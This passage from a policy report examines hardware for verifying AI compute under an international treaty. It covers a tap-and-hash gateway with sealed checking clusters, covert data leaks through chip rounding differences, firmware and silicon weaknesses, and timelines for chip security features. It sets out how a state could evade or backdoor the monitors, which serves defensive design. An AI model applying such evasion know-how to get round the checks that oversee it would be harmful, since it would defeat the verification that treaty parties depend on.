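5. The inspecting side's device might still hide a signal in the timing or the colour of the light. The state's own equipment therefore turns the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light before it leaves. Another splitter returns a copy of this to the inspecting side's device, which checks that the state hasn't changed the hashes.

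The state keeps the hashed data and a list of what it claims each stretch of traffic was. The hashes don't reveal the data, but they would expose any later change to it.

The second half checks a random sample, and can do so months afterwards:

6. The inspecting side picks some hashes and sends its choice into a sealed checking room in the state's own data centre. It uses a one-way link whose receiving end has no laser, so nothing can travel back along it.
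7. The state supplies the data for those hashes. At least three small computer clusters receive identical copies. The state trusts one, the inspecting side another and a third party the last, and they come from different supply chains.
8. Each cluster checks the data against the hash, then repeats the AI computation that the state says it ran. This needs fast AI chips, which nobody can fully vet. So a small, simple device controls each cluster's AI chips and gives them the inputs but not the answer that the state reported. A corrupted chip can't just copy the expected answer.
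9. The clusters also check whether the work was allowed, for example whether it used an approved model. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree. Both sides receive it, and it says as little as possible.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the state has failed the check. If the computation gives a different answer, or the clusters' results differ, the two sides have to investigate.

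| Part | Who supplies it | What the other side suspects | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing device | Inspecting side | It leaks secrets along with the hashes | Copies the output and recalculates the hashes |
| Device that re-sends the hashes | Inspected state | It changes the hashes | Compares what went in with what came out |
| Random-number devices | One from each side | They carry a hidden message | Contributes half of every number |
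| Checking clusters | Each side and a third party | They leak data or give a false verdict | Compares all the outputs before release |

This deals with two of the three uses of a backdoor, spying and false reporting, but not with remote shutdown. A spying circuit in the hashing device couldn't send out what it learned without being observed. A false report from the state's AI chips would have to be consistent with both the traffic that the other side's device had already hashed and a repeat of the computation on machines that the state didn't supply. But all traffic passes through the gateway, so a gateway that failed on command would cut off the data centre until someone replaced it. The system also can't remove a shutdown function from AI chips that the state has bought abroad.

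### What the system leaves open

The clusters protect against backdoors only if they don't share one. The fast chips in all three could easily come from TSMC, so the small controlling devices matter. They can use much older technology, which China and the United States could each make at home.

Requiring devices to give matching answers also lets a small amount of information leak. The inspecting side's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer, which would block the result and so pass on one bit of information. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

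The larger leak runs the other way. AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so a repeat of the computation may not match exactly, and the state could hide data in the permitted differences. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits for each token (roughly a word) that a model produces. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

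enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, with every chip busy and the state controlling all the outputs. Cankaya says the state can make exact repeats possible by recording details such as the software version and how many requests each chip handled together. If that works at scale, most of the leak disappears. By comparison, faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

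*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar design that accepts some mismatch between the recorded output and what an approved computation predicts, and measures it. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry.

Nobody has built the whole system yet. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation of the gateway handled 39 million bits a second, about 2,600 times too slow for one 100-gigabit link. Another team has built a device that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's plan, objected that the two sides would still need a trusted way to track chips, since a state could run a data centre that the inspectors didn't know about.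 Cankaya agreed, and thinks the solution is more political than technical.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that proves a statement without revealing the underlying data, could eventually replace the checking room. The state could prove that a model gave a certain output without showing the model to anyone else's machine. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, three A100s could do about 320 proofs a day, enough for a useful sample. But such proofs work with whole numbers and don't yet reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly.

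### Does openness help the attacker more?

A state that receives the full design of the monitoring equipment can more easily build a replica to practise on. It can also search the design for mistakes and tell nobody what it finds. Secrecy does make attacks harder, as researchers found when they had to reconstruct AMD's boot flaw.

Reverse-engineering a device is much easier for a state than for a smuggler. A national laboratory with the equipment in its own country can take a unit apart and recover most of the design, whereas a smuggling ring might have to wait for someone to publish it. The inspected state also won't install a device it isn't allowed to understand. Keeping the design secret would therefore delay that state's discovery of it by perhaps months or years, at the risk of having no agreement.

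The Bochum team's 2023 release of its images, designs and software is a small example of how openness can help both attackers and defenders. Dorschel and colleagues used the material to design a backdoor that this kind of imaging would miss, and the same work produced better detection software and a list of cells to avoid. A state could have found the look-alike cells by itself and kept them secret.

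So a treaty should require the designs to be published and keep secret only what has to be, such as the keys, the choice of samples and the dates of surprise visits. Cankaya's plan suits this because its security depends on each side checking the other's output, and knowing how a splitter works doesn't help anyone get past it. The case for publishing is weaker for a chip built only for export control. Outside review would still find mistakes, but no buyer's signature depends on it, and Nvidia has more reason to keep the details from smugglers.

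## Whether protection built against smugglers can be raised to treaty strength

Export rules are likely to put security features on AI chips years before any treaty does. If engineers could strengthen those features step by step, a treaty could use hardware that companies had already built and tested. CNAS recommends this approach. Ansari worries that it will take too long, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the AI chip is the best place for the strongest protection.

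### The case for starting with exports

CNAS starts from the fact that Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already sell chips with many of the necessary features. It proposes strengthening them in stages:

1. A firmware update gives exported chips an early kind of operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. This would be an extra precaution for sales already planned to places with a high risk of diversion.
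2. Manufacturers make the chips tamper-evident.
3. Later generations of chips move towards full tamper-proofing.

The argument's premises are that each stage is useful by itself, that using the hardware reveals its flaws before anyone relies on it in a harder setting, and that each stage prepares for the next. The Commerce Department could encourage manufacturers by allowing chips with better security into more countries. CNAS also wants the government to pay outsiders for finding flaws, beginning with a public prize for breaking the security features on today's chips.

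Even a breakable licence would hinder a smuggler who has no laboratory, so the premise about usefulness is sound. Learning from use is less certain, because it requires someone to attack the hardware. Smugglers have had easier methods, so a location check could run for years without facing a serious physical attack. Prizes for finding flaws could help if they were large enough, but Baker and colleagues report that even companies with prize programmes rarely offer more than $100,000 for a hardware flaw. A dealer who made about $50 million on one batch of smuggled chips could easily outbid them.

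The weakest premise is that each stage prepares for the next. A firmware update can't add tamper-evident packaging to a chip that relies on a firmware licence. Petrie calls firmware the fastest way to deploy an off-switch backed by hardware, but his more secure design, with thousands of security blocks, needs new generations of chips.

### What an update can fix

| Weakness discovered after sale | Remedy | Possible on chips already sold? |
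|---|---|---|
| Bug in replaceable firmware | Signed update | Yes, if the owner has to install it |
| Licence terms that are too loose | Stricter terms in the next licence | Yes |
| No seal or enclosure around the server | Fit one on site | Yes, in principle, where someone can reach the server |
| Bug in the read-only boot program | New chip | No |
| No circuit for detecting voltage faults | New chip | No |
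| Wrong public key built into the silicon | New chip | No |

Even a fixable flaw remains exploitable if the owner can avoid installing the fix. For example, the owner of an AMD Milan processor can reinstall old firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe a defence called rollback protection, in which the chip stores a version number and rejects any firmware that is too old. CNAS proposes a security module that would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. The owner would then have to install the fix to keep using the chip. But the Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch, so a smuggled chip could keep running without receiving an update.

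Only the company that signs a chip's firmware can issue an update. If China were inspecting Nvidia chips in American data centres and found a flaw in their firmware, it would depend on Nvidia to fix it.

### How long new chips would take

Stronger protection in the silicon requires new chips. Companies need time to design them, and it will take more time for the new chips to make up a larger share of the total than the old ones. The table assumes that serious work starts now.

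| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS: 18 months to 4 years | Development by leading companies | Mid-2028 to the end of 2030 |
| CNAS's estimate plus 4 years, as Ansari uses it | Development and wide deployment | Mid-2032 to the end of 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne: 3.7 to 7.9 years | Adding the hardware to all leading designs and displacing older chips | Mid-2030 to late 2034 |

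Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for design, which they call a rough estimate, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace older ones. The second figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis of how quickly older chips stop being useful for frontier work. Aarne also helped write the earlier CNAS proposal, so the similar results aren't independent confirmation.

"Displacement" here doesn't mean that the old chips are gone. Petrie and Aarne cite growth in installed Nvidia computing power of about 2.3 times a year. If old chips keep running and every new chip has the protection, the old chips' share of the total after *t* years is

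1 ÷ 2.3^t.

That comes to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. The leading AI companies would no longer need the old chips, but a state could still use them for a smaller forbidden project. China's current stock of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents would remain unprotected.

The calculation also assumes rapid growth in computing power. If a treaty slowed that growth to 30% a year, the old chips would take about eight and a half years to fall to 11%. A treaty meant to slow AI development could therefore delay the replacement of the chips that are hardest to verify.

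Governments could instead replace the old chips early. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as Nvidia shipped in 2023, at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. A more recent count found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would cost about $600 billion to replace at the same price.

These sums overstate the loss, since owners would have replaced the chips eventually. If the chips' ages were evenly spread and their value fell steadily to zero, they would have half their value left on average, and scrapping 4 million would waste about $60 billion. Inspectors would still have to see the old chips destroyed, because otherwise the state could keep them for secret use.

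In April 2026, Ansari still used the CNAS estimate of development time from January 2024. AI tools may since have shortened the design work, but they can't make owners replace their chips sooner. Ansari reports that neither the flexHEG design nor Petrie's off-switch had reached fabrication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that one version of flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. These estimates start from when serious work begins, so the finishing date gets later every year that companies don't begin.

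### Would the hardware be ready in time?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and how well they suit different kinds of agreement. Several of those best suited to a treaty still need basic research and development. These include on-chip counting of operations, proof of how a model was trained, and hardware off-switches. Ansari expects the most critical ones to take six to eight years or more.

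Governments can impose such features most easily while a few allied countries make nearly all advanced chips. This leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. If work began now, wide deployment would come just after the start of 2032 on the fastest estimate and about a year before 2036 on the slowest. The dates come from scenarios and are too imprecise to compare this closely, but they make another few years of delay look risky.

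Ansari suggests working in stages, starting with domestic rules, then agreements between two states, then a wider treaty. But Ansari objects to passing laws that assume the hardware already exists, and says governments should fund the research first.

Experience with exports may also improve the wrong features for a treaty. Engineers would learn a lot about protecting keys from years of location checks, but very little about counting operations without double-counting or recognising a disguised training run. If governments want their work on export hardware to help them prepare for a treaty, they should also pay for trials of those functions, perhaps in the data centres of companies that volunteer.

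The maturity problem is less severe for a treaty that allows plenty of inspections. Ansari also rates site inspections and power monitoring as good matches for a treaty, and both can be used today, at least in simple forms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. States willing to admit inspectors could therefore begin with less advanced chips, while states that want few foreigners on their sites would have to wait for better ones.

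The argument about a closing window applies more strongly to export controls than to a treaty. The United States can require a licence on chips sold to China without Beijing's consent, but only while China wants those chips. Under a treaty, Beijing could order Huawei to build the agreed features into Chinese chips, so verification would still be possible as chipmaking spread. It would be harder, though, because the United States would have to trust hardware made by the state it was inspecting.

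### Checking a chip with the same chip

Baker and colleagues see problems that more time might not solve, some of which concern the industry's habits. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and researchers and the companies found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia has said it has no programme that rewards people for finding flaws, and it uses a general-purpose control processor, though many experts would prefer a separate security module.

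Using a fast AI chip to check its own work has other weaknesses. Designers have to trade security against speed and an early release date, and the inspecting side may trust neither the chip's makers nor the building it runs in. Unless companies make a major effort, Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws that let states get around them.

*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a forum post about protected execution areas, argues that most of their past failures reflect weak demand for high security. Intel once protected the memory in these areas against replayed old data, but removed the protection because it slowed the processor. Leaks commonly come from processors working ahead on instructions they may not need. Researchers have designed safer ways to do this, but manufacturers haven't adopted them.

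This is a good reason to expect better-protected chips if governments or customers insist on them. Export rules could supply some of the demand, as CNAS hopes. But a manufacturer will probably provide only the protection an export law requires, and lawmakers targeting smugglers have little reason to require protection against a state laboratory. Higher demand also can't make a rival's factory trustworthy or let engineers change the hardware of chips already made.

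Baker and colleagues therefore want a treaty to rely on separate devices as well, such as network taps and power sensors. Engineers can design these for security alone, let both sides examine them, and attach some versions to existing chips. They are also cheaper to replace. If inspectors discovered a fatal flaw in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, new chips would cost $3 billion, while new monitoring equipment within Cankaya's cost limit would cost at most $300 million.

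Outside devices, by contrast, have to infer what happens inside the chip from its traffic or power use, and a state might disguise forbidden work so that both look normal. On-chip features have direct access to the code and data, and Baker and colleagues think they could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also accept that existing features may be secure enough, and that better ones might be feasible later, after states have started with methods that are ready sooner. Their position therefore allows a gradual rollout, as long as the first treaty doesn't depend on the chips alone.

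Ansari cites a warning by Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench existing power. Baker and colleagues, including Heim, urge caution about verification hardware that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Better engineering wouldn't remove these concerns. Stronger tamper resistance makes the risk of abuse more serious, because a chip's owner has less chance of escaping if the authority that controls the hardware abuses that power.

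### What a treaty could reuse

A chip registry would be useful for a treaty, but an export registry would have large gaps. It would list American chips sold abroad but not those in American data centres or any made by Huawei. The treaty parties would have to add these chips and give each other access to the records.

Giving each chip a different key would carry over too, as long as new chips generated their own keys, so that China needn't suspect Nvidia of keeping copies. Tested seals could carry over with little change. So could software that automatically checks whether a computing job follows the rules, since Petrie and Aarne expect progress on it to transfer to dedicated hardware that receives the same information.

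The results of attacks on anti-smuggling protection may be the most valuable thing to carry over to a treaty. If paid teams had measured the cost of extracting keys from 1,000 exported chips, treaty negotiators would have figures for both the fixed cost and the cost per chip, and could judge how many inspections were needed to supplement the hardware.

Secret designs would be much harder to reuse, since a rival state is unlikely to trust them. The chips' history would add to the suspicion. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act's purpose as slowing China's AI progress and giving the United States more time. China would have good reason to closely examine any treaty hardware that grew out of the Act.

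Control of the licensing keys may be the hardest thing to change later. Suppose exported chips accept only licences signed with a key held by the US government. If the matching public key is in rewritable memory, a signed update could replace it with a rule requiring approval from both Washington and Beijing. If the key is built into the silicon, as in Petrie's off-switch, no update can remove it. Washington could offer to split its private key between the two governments, but Beijing couldn't be sure the Americans had destroyed every complete copy.

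Designers could avoid this by making the rule for approving licences replaceable from the start. Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design allows updates that change who must approve future updates. However, an attacker who forged one such update could take control of the lock. A sensible compromise would be to require several independent signatures, as Petrie recommends, even for export licences.

### Years to study the lock

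A gradual rollout would also give a future treaty party time to learn how to defeat the hardware. If exported chips had early versions of the treaty features, Chinese laboratories could spend years searching smuggled ones for flaws. By the time China signed a treaty, it might already have developed an attack and only need to apply it to more chips.

A laboratory that found a flaw would have reason to keep it secret. Using it to help smugglers would risk alerting Nvidia, which could then change the next generation of chips. A government could gain far more by saving the flaw to violate a treaty later. Export enforcement might therefore seem to work well while the most capable attacker was holding its method back.

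An attack is more likely to work on later chips if manufacturers reuse more of the old design. A voltage attack by Robert Buhren and colleagues worked on three generations of AMD processors. If a treaty relied on chips with the same boot program and security processor as earlier exports, a flaw discovered in 2028 could still be exploited in 2034.

Replacing the parts that an attacker could have studied would be a better precaution than delaying all security features until a treaty. Delay would leave smugglers unhindered and give defenders no experience, and the inspected state would still have plenty of time with the hardware once the treaty began. Engineers could keep the general method that had survived testing but write a new boot program, change the layout of the security circuits and generate new keys. New code can bring new mistakes, so before anyone relied on a version, independent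 teams would have to attack it with budgets and laboratories closer to a state's than a smuggler's.
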